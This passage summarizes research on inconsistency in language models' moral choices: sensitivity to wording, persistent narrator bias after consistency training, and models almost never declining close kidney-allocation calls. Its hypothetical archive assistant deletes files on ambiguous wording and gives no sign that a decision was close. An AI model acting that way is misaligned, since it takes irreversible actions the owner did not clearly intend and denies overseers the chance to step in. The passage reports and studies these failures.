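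Wording can change a model's choice even without randomness. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports forced choices between values by eight models, with the software always taking the most probable word. The models gave the same answer to all five versions of a dilemma in only 57% to 69% of cases. They were least consistent when the competing values were closely related, such as security and concern for everyone's welfare. An archive assistant this sensitive to wording might delete when the owner writes "clean up" and sort when the owner writes "tidy". It would be as inconsistent as an assistant that draws a new hypothesis each time, but its choices would depend on phrasing, so how often it made each one need not be related to the posterior.

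Making a model's answers more consistent doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on rewards the model gave to its own moral arguments. Afterwards, the model kept its answers when the material was reordered. But in 44.0% of cases it still sided with the narrator whichever party told the story, compared with 45.3% before training. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced that to 26.8% without any training.

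Models also rarely treat a moral choice as too close to call. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people and language models chose which patient should receive a kidney, and could flip a coin instead. When the considerations were closely balanced, people often declined to choose, while the models almost always picked a patient. An assistant that behaved this way with an owner's archive would not show that a decision had been close, so the owner would have no reason to step in.
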